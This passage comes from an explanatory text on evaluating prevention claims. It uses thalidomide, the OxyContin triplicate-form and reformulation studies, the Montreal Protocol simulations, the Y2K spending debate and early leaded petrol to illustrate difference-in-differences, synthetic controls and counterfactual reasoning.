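That company was Richardson-Merrell, which applied to both governments in September 1960. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that Canadian officials reviewed a 500-page submission and approved the drug in under 11 weeks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep objecting. She asked for more evidence, first because of reports of nerve damage in long-term users, and later because she wanted to know whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. She still had not approved it 14 months after the application, when Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide.

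President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal in 1962 (Associated Press, 2012), and people still cite the episode as proof that American rules worked. But Canada and Japan also required approval before sale, and officials in both countries approved thalidomide. Of the four countries in the table that required approval, two granted it. Four cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they suggest that a rule of this kind, with a typical reviewer, was about as likely to let thalidomide through as to stop it.

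Kelsey could not have kept thalidomide off the US market without the rule that companies had to apply before selling a drug. *The History of Thalidomide* notes that Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs because of the disaster, so a British official with the same doubts in 1960 would have had no application to refuse. Kelsey also benefited from timing. If doctors in Germany and Australia had taken two more years to link the drug to birth defects, she would have had to hold off the company for more than three years, with nerve damage as her main argument.

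American controls also failed to keep thalidomide out completely. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, by a survivors' group, disputes the common belief that the drug was never available there. Merrell had given samples to more than a thousand doctors for what it called clinical trials, and the law at the time placed few limits on such trials.

A stricter rule might have helped less than expected. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody had tested the drug on pregnant animals before people took it, and researchers produced the birth defects in animals only five months after the withdrawal. Rabbits are susceptible to this effect, but rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, largely resist it. If a law passed in 1955 had required tests on pregnant rats, those tests could have missed the danger.

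### Adding time to the comparison

Thalidomide is an easy case for comparison because its characteristic defects were almost unknown before the drug. Most technology harms, such as overdose deaths, already have a background rate that differs from place to place and changes from year to year. If a state with strict prescribing rules has fewer overdose deaths than its neighbour, it may always have had fewer. If its deaths rise after it adopts a rule, they may have been rising everywhere.

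The *difference-in-differences* method deals with both problems by comparing changes instead of levels:

effect = (T after − T before) − (C after − C before)

Suppose a state with a rule goes from 8 overdose deaths per 100,000 people to 10, while a state without it goes from 6 to 13. The rule seems to have added 2 deaths per 100,000 if we look only at the first state, and to have prevented 3 if we compare the two states only in the later period. The difference in differences subtracts the second state's change from the first's, (10 − 8) − (13 − 6) = −5, so the estimate is that the rule prevented 5 deaths per 100,000. This assumes that without the rule, the first state's rate would have risen by 7, as the other state's did, from 8 to 15.

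The calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the rule, the two states' figures would have risen by the same amount. Nobody can check this for the years after the rule, but researchers can check whether the figures moved together in the years before. Wagenaar and Komro recommend collecting dozens or hundreds of observations where possible, because researchers with only one measurement before a law and one after can mistake ordinary fluctuation for an effect.

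When no single place has followed a similar path, researchers can use a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several comparison places, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the place of interest before the change. Suppose a state with the rule started at 5 deaths per 100,000, and two states without it started at 4 and 7. Weighting the state at 4 by two thirds and the state at 7 by one third also gives 5. If those two states later reach 9 and 15, their weighted average reaches 11. If the state with the rule reached only 8, it did better than its synthetic control by 3 deaths per 100,000. In practice, researchers match many years at once, so a coincidence in one year has little effect. Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used the method in 2010 to evaluate California's tobacco control programme.

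### OxyContin and the triplicate states

In January 1996 the American company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a painkiller containing the opioid oxycodone. Each pill released a large dose over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed it could take the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted it to family doctors for long-term pain, falsely claiming that it carried less risk of abuse than other opioids. American overdose deaths rose for the next two decades, and plaintiffs have blamed the drug in thousands of lawsuits.

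Purdue launched OxyContin nationwide, so there is no state without the drug to use as a comparison. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) uses a partial substitute, the states that had stricter prescribing rules. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs on special triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. In California in 2001, only 57.6% of physicians had requested the forms.

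Purdue's internal documents, later made public through court cases, show that the company knew this. Its 1995 focus groups found doctors in triplicate states unenthusiastic, and its hired researchers advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". In process tracing terms, that sentence is close to a "smoking gun" for the link between the forms and the marketing. It dates from before the harm, and Purdue had no reason to invent it.

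Sales followed the same pattern. In 2000, distributors shipped over two and a half times as much OxyContin per person to states without the forms as to the five states with them. Hydrocodone, a similar opioid, mostly fell outside the triplicate rules, and its distribution per person was nearly identical in the two groups. If people in the five states had wanted fewer painkillers, hydrocodone sales should have been lower there too.

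To estimate the effect on deaths, Alpert and colleagues extended the simple formula to every state and year from 1983 to 2017:

y(s,t) = α(s) + γ(t) + Σ β(k) × [s had no triplicate forms in 1996] × [t = k] + ε(s,t)

In this equation, y is the overdose death rate in state s in year t, α accounts for fixed differences between states, γ accounts for changes common to the whole country, and ε is the remaining variation. The brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over years k. Each β is the extra rise in the death rate by year k in states without the forms.

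Before 1996, the states with forms had higher overdose death rates than the others, but rates in the two groups moved in parallel. Within a few years of OxyContin's launch, the states without forms had the higher rates. By 2002 their rate had risen by 2.2 deaths per 100,000 more than the rate in states with forms, and by 2017 the difference was 11.3. Averages over longer periods appear below, alongside synthetic control estimates.

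| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 a year without the forms | Rise over the estimated counterfactual | Synthetic control estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% | 2.1 |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% | 5.1 |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% | 6.9 |

From 1996 to 2017, states without triplicate prescription forms averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 4.21 lower, or 34%, if those states had had the forms when OxyContin arrived. About 200 million people lived in those states, so the estimate implies about 8,400 fewer deaths a year, or about 185,000 over 22 years.

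### Could something else explain the gap?

Four of the five triplicate states are among the largest in the country, but state size does not seem to explain the gap. It grew when Alpert and colleagues compared the triplicate states with the four largest states without forms, Florida, Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, and it remained when they compared only the most populous urban counties. Better drug control in general does not seem to explain the gap either, because it was larger still against states that had other kinds of prescription monitoring in 1996. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease, which many researchers attribute to economic despair, did not follow the pattern of overdose deaths.

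To check whether luck could explain the result, the researchers repeated the calculation for other sets of five states, as if those had been the triplicate states. No other set had growth in deaths as low as the real triplicate states in all three periods. This kind of test matters more here than it would in a study with hundreds of cases, because with only five triplicate states, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty give ranges that are too narrow.

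Indiana and Michigan are the most informative check. Both dropped their triplicate forms in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch, and their doctors were still prescribing little oxycodone in 1995. If the forms had worked by instilling cautious habits, some protection should have lasted. Instead, overdose deaths in the two states rose almost exactly as in states that had never had forms. The five states that still had forms in 1996 dropped them by 2004, but their advantage continued.

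Alpert and colleagues conclude that the forms worked mainly by steering Purdue's initial marketing to other states. The company then concentrated on doctors who already prescribed a lot of opioids, which reinforced the early differences between states. The researchers have no figures for marketing by state in the 1990s, but from 2013 to 2016, OxyContin-related payments to doctors were still 44% to 71% higher per person in states without forms.

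### From five states to fifty

A prevention claim about OxyContin usually concerns the whole country, for example that far fewer people would have died if every state had required triplicate forms in 1996. The five states are good evidence for the compliance and effect links. They are also evidence for much of the substitution link, because Alpert and colleagues counted all overdose deaths, including those from heroin and fentanyl. If people in triplicate states had turned to other drugs in equal numbers, the gap in deaths would have closed.

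The national claim, however, goes beyond what the comparison shows. Purdue could neglect five states because it had 45 others. If every state had required the forms, it would have had to sell to reluctant doctors or give up on the product, and since it expected a blockbuster, it might well have sold harder. It might also have fought the form requirement. Its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 to influence the rules on opioid prescribing in triplicate states. The 34% estimate is therefore a better guide to the effect of one more state adopting the forms than to the effect of every state adopting them.

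The evidence that states would have adopted controls in time is weaker still. California introduced its prescription forms in 1939 and the other four states followed between 1961 and 1982, all to stop the misuse of controlled drugs in general. Because the forms predate OxyContin, states could not have adopted them in response to it, which helps the comparison. But it also means the five states offer no example of a legislature that saw the danger of OxyContin and acted. In the mid-1990s opinion was moving away from such controls. Medical bodies were urging doctors to treat pain more aggressively, and two states had just abolished their forms.

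Some patients in triplicate states probably went without effective pain relief. Alpert and colleagues did not try to measure how many, so their study gives an incomplete picture of whether the rule was worthwhile. They also extrapolated from their results that OxyContin explains 79% of the national rise in overdose deaths since 1996. That estimate depends on what would have happened with no OxyContin at all, a situation no state resembled, so it deserves less confidence than the comparison between states.

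### The reformulation of 2010

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin pill and sold only a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. The change lets researchers test another prevention claim, that a safer design would have saved lives. It also lets them directly measure how much users switched to other drugs, which is rarely possible.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when each national trend changed direction. Prescription opioid use stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. The heroin death rate quadrupled over the next four years. None of the seven other opioids tracked by the Drug Enforcement Administration showed a similar drop at that time, which counts against a general crackdown as the cause. Combined deaths from heroin and prescription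 opioids did not fall. The researchers concluded that each death the reformulated pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

Purdue reformulated OxyContin nationwide in 2010, so there were no unaffected states to use as a comparison. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how much people had misused OxyContin beforehand. States with high and low misuse had nearly identical levels and trends in heroin deaths before 2010. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest. The estimates imply that the reformulation caused as much as 80% of the threefold national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, and had no net effect on total overdose deaths.

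*The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2021) followed the same states for four more years and found a worse outcome. As dealers gained customers, they began mixing cheap fentanyl into heroin and later into cocaine. In 2013 the national overdose rate was 1.7 per 100,000 higher than it would have been without the reformulation, a rise of 14%. By 2017 it was 11.6 per 100,000 higher, which made it more than double the estimated rate without the reformulation. A study that stopped in 2013 would have missed most of this harm. Multiplying the four links can't give a result below zero, so it can't account for an intervention that causes net harm by driving people to something deadlier.

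The 2017 figure is an extrapolation to a hypothetical country where nobody had misused OxyContin before 2010, so its exact size is uncertain. It also overlaps with the estimate for OxyContin's introduction, so the two cannot be added. For example, a person who became dependent on OxyContin in 2005 and died of fentanyl in 2016 counts towards both.

Users also had legal alternatives. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, traced shipments of Opana ER, another high-dose opioid that people could crush. Its use roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, offsetting about 41% of the fall in OxyContin. When its manufacturer reformulated it too, in early 2012, more users moved to heroin. If Opana ER had not been available, growth in heroin deaths in comparable states could have been up to a third lower between 2009 and 2016. Substitution therefore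 depends partly on what regulators do about similar products at the same time.

Not everyone accepts that the reformulation was the main cause. Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, describe the findings as mixed, and some researchers date the move to heroin before 2010. Heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but that does not explain the sharp break in 2010. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, a 2024 study of West Virginia, considers another possible cause, the general fall in prescription supplies. The four main American papers on OxyContin also come from an overlapping group of six economists who rely largely on the same death records. Graham and colleagues provide some reassurance, having reached a compatible result with shipment data from Australia.

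If the rival explanation is right, the lesson about substitution barely changes, because in both accounts dependent users turn to heroin as pills become scarce. The date of the restriction seems to matter more. In 1996 few people depended on OxyContin, and deaths in the triplicate states also grew more slowly through the heroin and fentanyl years. By 2010 many people already depended on opioids, and heroin dealers were ready to supply them. The two cases illustrate Collingridge's dilemma with data, but the forms and the new pill were different kinds of restriction, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

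### When comparison misleads

Comparing two places can mislead when a rule in one affects the other. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues found in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy during the Opioid Epidemic* that when states began monitoring prescriptions electronically, some long-term users obtained them from doctors in other states. Suppose two states would each have had 10 deaths, and a rule in one merely moves 2 of its deaths to the other. The states then record 8 and 12 deaths, which suggests that the rule prevented 4 deaths when it prevented none.

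Spillovers can also hide a real effect. Powell and Pacula think that fentanyl markets spread from states with high OxyContin misuse into neighbouring states with low misuse, which raised deaths in the comparison states and made the reformulation look less harmful than it was. In the triplicate study, spillovers probably biased the comparison in both directions. Pills and dealers crossing into California or New York would have narrowed the gap between states, while any sales effort Purdue shifted from those states to Ohio or Florida would have widened it. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

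Places that adopt a rule early may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcome. A state might act because its problem is already severe, which can make the rule look useless or even harmful. Or it might act because its health department is unusually capable, and the rule then gets credit for the department's other work. The triplicate states started with more overdose deaths, partly because of cocaine, and Alpert and colleagues excluded cocaine deaths to check that these had not driven the result. No equivalent check is possible for thalidomide, because comparing one drug in six countries cannot show how many other harmful drugs an East German committee or an FDA reviewer would have stopped. Wagenaar and Komro advise repeating a study wherever another jurisdiction adopts a similar law, since the next adopter is unlikely to share the first one's peculiarities.

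## The ozone layer and the year 2000 bug: when the harm did not come

The Boeing and drug cases start from a harm that happened. People also make the reverse claim, that a harm never came because governments acted. They say this about the ozone layer, which a 1987 treaty protects, and about the year 2000 bug, which engineers spent years repairing. The adoption and compliance links are easy to judge in such cases because somebody did act. The dispute is about whether the harm would have come without that action.

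The economist W. Brian Arthur told a parable about the year 2000 bug in Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000). Just before the year 1000, a German town hears that the new age will bring rats, and it hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain about the money. The story illustrates the prevention paradox, in which successful prevention looks like a false alarm because the better it works, the less harm there is to see. Some writers call this the preparedness paradox. Epidemiologists use "prevention paradox" for a different idea, that most cases of a disease can occur among people at low risk because there are so many of them.

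The paradox does not support the rat preventers either. Suppose their methods work 95% of the time. The chance of a quiet new year was then 95% if the rats were really coming and 100% if they were not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was real should lower that to 49%. A town that hired nobody would provide better evidence. If such a town had only a 10% chance of escaping a real plague of rats, and it saw no rats, the probability falls to about 9%.

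There is only one ozone layer, so researchers have to simulate what would have happened to it without protection. For the year 2000 bug, they can compare countries and firms that spent little on preparing for it with those that spent more.

### How a "world avoided" simulation works

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms to the molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. They hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 of what the chlorine would do:

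Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone loss is far faster over Antarctica. Icy clouds form there in the extreme cold of winter, and reactions on their particles release chlorine from otherwise harmless compounds. When the sun returns in spring, this chlorine opens the ozone hole, which scientists reported in 1985. Two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits the production of CFCs and similar gases.

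Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a future without limits on ozone-depleting gases. They assumed that production of these gases grew by 3% a year. Their model calculates atmospheric chemistry, heating by sunlight and air movement together, so a change in one alters the others. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Severe loss over the poles lasted all year instead of only one season.

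The most dramatic result is the collapse of ozone over the tropics, which a model with fixed temperatures would have missed. As ozone disappears, air over the tropics rises faster, which cools the stratosphere there. Around 2053 the simulated tropics become cold enough for the chemical reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and by 2058 ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere has fallen almost to zero. In northern mid-latitudes, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubles in summer by 2060.

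Later work added the effect on plants. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021), led by Paul Young of Lancaster University, used a chain of models. A chemistry-climate model supplied the ozone loss, and further models calculated the weather, the damage to plants from ultraviolet light, and the carbon that plants and soil would store. Young told the earth-science magazine Eos that by about 2100, plants in a world without the treaty would take up only 15% as much carbon as in the world with it. The extra carbon dioxide left in the air, 115 to 235 parts per million, would add 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. CFCs also trap heat themselves, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C by the end of the century. Each model relies on the results of the one before it, so any error in the first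 carries through to the last.

The estimates for human health come from a similar chain. UCAR's *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits* describes a model that traces how changes in ozone affect ultraviolet light, and in turn illness, among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. In the model, the treaty prevents 443 million cases of skin cancer, about 2.3 million deaths from it and 63 million cases of cataract. These figures cover only the United States, which is easy to miss in a headline such as Scientific American's *Landmark Ozone Treaty Could Prevent More Than 400 Million Cases of Cancer*. They also include the effect of the treaty's amendments, up to the most recent, and not just the 1987 text. Without the treaty, people who burned in minutes would probably have spent less time in the sun, which would have meant fewer cancers but also less time for life outdoors.

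Researchers can check much of this against the real world. Laboratory measurements confirm the reactions, and scientists can run the same kind of model with actual emissions. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) plots measured ozone beside the range of results from a set of such models. But a single year's ozone hole is a poor check. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a peak shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. According to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles. NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, blamed the weather for that year's greater loss and said that recovery was still on track. WMO reports that the 2022 international assessment expected ozone to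 return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

### How much depends on the growth rate

Laboratory experiments cannot test the assumption that CFC production would have kept growing by 3% a year. Both Newman and Young relied on it, and the official scenarios that NOAA describes assume 2% or 3% after 1987. Velders, Andersen and colleagues (2007) give reasons for growth rates of this size in *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, including that markets for refrigeration and air conditioning typically grow about as fast as the economy. World CFC production rose from about 850,000 tonnes in 1979 to 1.17 million in 1987, or 4.1% a year. So 3% was a cautious estimate for the 1980s, but the simulation extends it for most of a century.

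The table shows what different rates imply if production starts from its 1987 level. The running total matters because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

| Yearly change after 1987 | Production in 2065, compared with 1987 | Total produced, 1988–2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% growth | 10 times | 363 million tonnes |
| 2% growth | 4.7 times | 220 million tonnes |
| 1% growth | 2.2 times | 139 million tonnes |
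| No growth | The same | 91 million tonnes |
| 2% decline | One fifth | 45 million tonnes |

Growth of 2% instead of 3% lowers the total by 39% over the whole period, but by only 17% up to 2020. The projections for the first few decades after the treaty are therefore much more certain than those for the 2060s. The tropical collapse is especially sensitive to the growth rate because it begins only when the air gets cold enough, so slower growth could delay it for decades or prevent it.

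The results also depend on which event the analyst removes. Velders and colleagues compared two worlds, one without the treaty and one without Molina and Rowland's warning. They measured the gases' effect on the climate as radiative forcing, the extra heat trapped per square metre of the Earth's surface.

| Scenario | Assumed yearly growth | Forcing from ozone-depleting gases in 2010 (watts per square metre) | Equivalent delay in warming from carbon dioxide |
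|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | None assumed | 0.32 | Not applicable |
| No treaty in 1987 | 2–3% | 0.60–0.65 | 7–12 years |
| No warning in 1974 | 3% | About 0.8 | 13–18 years |
| No warning in 1974 | 7% | About 1.6 | 31–45 years |

*Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer*, an August 2026 fact sheet from the advocacy group IGSD, credits the reduction in these gases with delaying warming by "up to 45 years". That matches the top of the range for a world with no warning and 7% growth. The delay from the treaty alone is 7 to 12 years.

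### Would production have fallen without the treaty?

Some of the action against CFCs came before 1987. After the warning, many North Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs. The United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden banned or discouraged CFCs in most personal-care sprays. World production fell from about 910,000 tonnes in 1974 to 850,000 in 1979. Even at 3% growth a year, it would have reached 1.05 million tonnes by 1979, so actual production was about a fifth lower.

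The effect of the limits on sprays did not last. Sprays with CFCs stayed on sale in Europe and Asia, although American shops already sold alternatives. The limits also did not slow growth in other uses. Producers found new customers for CFCs as solvents, in foams and in fire protection, and sales for refrigeration kept growing. By 1987 production was 29% above its 1974 level.

Substitutes existed for most uses. Velders and colleagues estimate that, without turning to other fluorocarbons, industry replaced about 80% of the ozone-depleting gases it would otherwise be using. Firms changed their manufacturing processes, used different products or did without. But these changes came quickly only once companies faced a binding treaty and strong evidence of damage. CFC-free sprays spread slowly in the years before the treaty, which suggests that having a substitute was not enough.

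Governments would still have reacted to the ozone hole at some point. Scientists had found it by 1987 and soon traced it to CFCs, as they would have done without a treaty. The scenarios leave out any such reaction, and Velders and colleagues acknowledge that production might have fallen for other reasons. In a Lancaster University press release quoted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*, Young said that "we can hope that we never would have reached" the world he simulated. In Levy's terms, history might have returned to its course through a later treaty.

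The Montreal Protocol almost certainly prevented serious damage. A treaty ten years later, after a decade of 3% growth, would have added at least 14 million tonnes of CFCs to the air, more than eleven years of production at the 1987 rate, and worsened ozone loss for decades. But that is only about 4% of the 363 million tonnes in the scenario of growth until 2065. The chemistry implies a loss of two thirds of the ozone layer if nobody responds to eighty years of worsening evidence, but a late treaty is a much more likely alternative.

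### The year 2000 bug

In the early decades of computing, programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. A computer that stored 2000 as "00" might read it as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a valid card. Engineers feared that thousands of such errors at midnight on 31 December 1999 would set off further failures in power supplies, banks and transport. Many also suspected that the chips inside lifts and factory equipment had the same flaw.

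In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) cites an estimate that the world spent as much as US$500 billion on repairs and replacements for the year 2000 bug. He also gives an official figure of A$12 billion for Australia, but suspects that it is too high because the federal government, which was more thorough than most, spent only A$544 million. Little went wrong when the date changed. Australia and New Zealand reported nothing worse than a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date, and a Slovenian magazine carried an incorrect publication date. The most serious fault in these accounts, mentioned in The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, put an American spy satellite out of action for a few days.

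John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's council on the problem, defended the spending shortly after the new year by saying that the world as people knew it would have ended if nobody had done any more work after early 1998. Quiggin responded by looking at countries that had done little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and Italian repairs covered only critical systems. Most of Eastern Europe almost ignored the bug. In November 1999 a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but those countries had no more trouble than Britain did. Schools and small firms that had made no preparations also reopened without difficulty.

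Quiggin published his doubts in September 1999, so his argument does not depend on hindsight. He pointed out that many organisations had already started their 2000 financial year. He later added, writing as John Q (2009) in *An echo of Y2K*, that some had done so in April or July 1999, well before they finished their repairs. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure in a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

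That estimate is uncertain, because if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, and they were independent, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. By Gartner's proportions, three expected failures in 1999 would mean five or six in 2000. The quiet year was good evidence against a general collapse but could not rule out a few dangerous failures. Financial-year dates also affect accounting software more than the systems that run a power station. Quiggin allowed for this by recommending that critical systems be repaired in advance and the rest left to "fix on failure", the usual way of dealing with software faults.

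He also explained why so many organisations spent more than that. Managers who argued for waiting would get little credit if nothing broke and would face blame or a lawsuit if something did, while those who overspent could attribute the quiet new year to the repairs. The amount spent is therefore weak evidence of how serious the danger was, since cautious managers would have spent heavily whether it was large or small.

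### The replies to Quiggin

Italian firms bought much of their software from the same companies as American firms, so they could install versions already repaired for American customers. The comparison then has the same flaw as a drug study in which one state's rule affects its neighbours. Quiggin replies that the official account had emphasised checking vast numbers of individual devices, which nobody abroad could do for Italy. This reply is strong for embedded chips and for programs that a firm had written for itself, but weaker for standard office software.

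He also asks why Australia didn't copy Italy and let others do the work. That could have worked for Australia, but not for every country at once. As with the triplicate prescription forms, the comparison measures what one more participant's effort achieved, given what the others did. It suggests that much of Australia's spending was wasteful, but it doesn't show that the United States could have skipped its own spending.

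Late starters may also have learned from the early ones which systems were worth checking. If so, Italy's small programme succeeded partly because larger ones had shown which systems had problems. This is a fair defence of what the United States did in 1997, but a poor one of what organisations elsewhere were still doing in 1999, when the same lessons were available to them.

Another defence is that many faults went unreported. The American council's final report noted that companies tend not to mention problems they fix quickly, and that in surveys before the new year over 70% of companies said they had already had a fault from the bug. Quiggin accepts this but argues that if small firms repaired their faults so quickly that nobody noticed, then fixing on failure worked for them. Unreported faults can explain the lack of news about small failures, but they hardly explain it for the large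 ones that Koskinen feared.

Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's commission on the year 2000 bug, argued that countries that spent little preparing for it depended less on technology. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that Logan was responding to the research company IDC, which put the cost of the hype at US$70 billion. Logan's argument is reasonable for Vietnam or Bulgaria, two of the countries he named, but not for Italy, a rich country full of computers. Quiggin adds that places with older equipment should have suffered more, because the bug was worst in old programs.

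These replies weaken the comparison, but it still counts as evidence. Suppose that if Koskinen was right about the danger, shared repairs still gave Italy an even chance of escaping serious trouble. If Quiggin was right, Italy was almost certain to escape. Italy's quiet new year then about halves the odds of Koskinen's claim against Quiggin's. Eastern Europe and the small firms each reduce those odds further, but by less than half, because the same shared repairs might have protected them too. A more modest claim, that repairs to critical systems prevented some costly failures, fits all of this evidence. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some minor problems and had side benefits. Rankin (2000), in *Rankin On Thursday*, went further, arguing within a week of the new year that the benefits had exceeded the costs.

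### The record that would have settled it

The ozone and computer claims both start from a real mechanism, since CFCs destroy ozone and some computers read 00 as 1900. Chemists have tested each step from the release of CFCs from a spray can to the thinning of the ozone layer, so the main uncertainty is human behaviour. Nobody tested the steps from a wrong date to a national emergency on a comparable scale, so the case for the largest repair programmes depended on anecdotes and on consultants who sold the repairs.

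An engineer can copy a system, set the copy's clock past midnight and see what breaks. A government could have gathered better evidence by asking a random sample of organisations to do this before any repairs, and to record each fault, what it would have disrupted and what the repair cost. The sample would have to be random, because firms that volunteered their worst stories would make the problem look larger than it was. If one firm in twenty had a serious fault, a sample of 1,000 would include about 50 of them, give or take 14.

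The same records would show which systems needed repair in advance. Early repair saves money when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of checking and repairing now, p is the probability of failure without repair, and F is the full cost of a failure, including lost business. With invented figures, a shop that would pay $10,000 for early repairs and lose $15,000 from a failure should repair early only if the probability of failure is above two thirds. An air traffic control centre that would pay $1 million to avoid a $50 million failure should act at anything above 2%.

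A follow-up in January 2000 could then have compared faults in firms that had repaired their software early with faults in firms that had waited, and recorded who supplied each firm's software. If the firms that waited had avoided trouble only where suppliers had already sent repairs, the defenders of the spending would have been largely right. If they had also avoided trouble with old, unrepaired programs, Quiggin would have been largely right. Instead, Australia published a 17-page report that did not try to weigh costs against benefits, and the American council published a final report of about 30 pages, mostly about its own activities.

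## Leaded petrol: could it have been stopped in 1925?

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, brought the makers of leaded petrol and their critics together at a conference in Washington. The company that sold the additive suspended sales that day. If leaded petrol could have been stopped before it spread, this was probably the time. The conference led to a committee of American scientists, which in 1926 asked the government to keep studying, year after year, how lead in petrol affected people. Congress never funded the work.

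### From first sale to conference

In 1922 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, the premature ignition of fuel that kept engineers from building more powerful engines. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) uses government files to reconstruct how officials handled the risk. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang over busy streets. A senior official opposed a government study because it might take a year. The Surgeon General asked the makers instead, and Midgley replied that they had no experimental data but expected the average street to be almost free of lead.

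General Motors then paid the Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to test exhaust fumes on animals. By August 1924 the contract let the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had set up to sell the additive, approve the results before publication.

In the last week of October 1924, tetraethyl lead poisoned 40 of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Five of them died, and others had tremors and hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that exhaust fumes posed no danger to the public. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, called the bureau's report inadequate.

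The deaths frightened the public but were weak evidence about traffic fumes. The workers had handled a concentrated liquid that passes through the skin, while a running engine breaks down most of the additive and releases lead dust. The liquid would have killed those men whether or not the lead dust was dangerous, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

At the conference, industry speakers argued that leaded petrol would save oil, which many expected to run short, and blamed careless workers for the deaths. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, pointed out that a factory can control its dust and asked, "how are you going to control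 the whole country?" Most of the other health experts wanted proof of harm before supporting a ban.

### What the committee could and could not find

The committee that the Surgeon General appointed after the conference worked for seven months and examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 were drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol, 57 did similar work with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The committee found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol if proper regulations controlled it.

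A study with 134 exposed men could easily have missed a serious problem. If one exposed man in a hundred had developed recognisable poisoning, there would still have been a 26% chance of finding no cases. At a rate of one in 500, the chance would have been 76%, even though that rate would mean thousands of cases among millions of drivers. The study also included no children, who turned out to suffer most.

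The committee warned that wider use might create dangers it could not have observed, and that small amounts of lead stored in the body might cause chronic disease after many years. According to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee, 2013), the members left a colleague's recommendation to keep looking for alternatives out of their final report. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, and the Ethyl Corporation accepted it voluntarily, which removed the pressure for binding rules.

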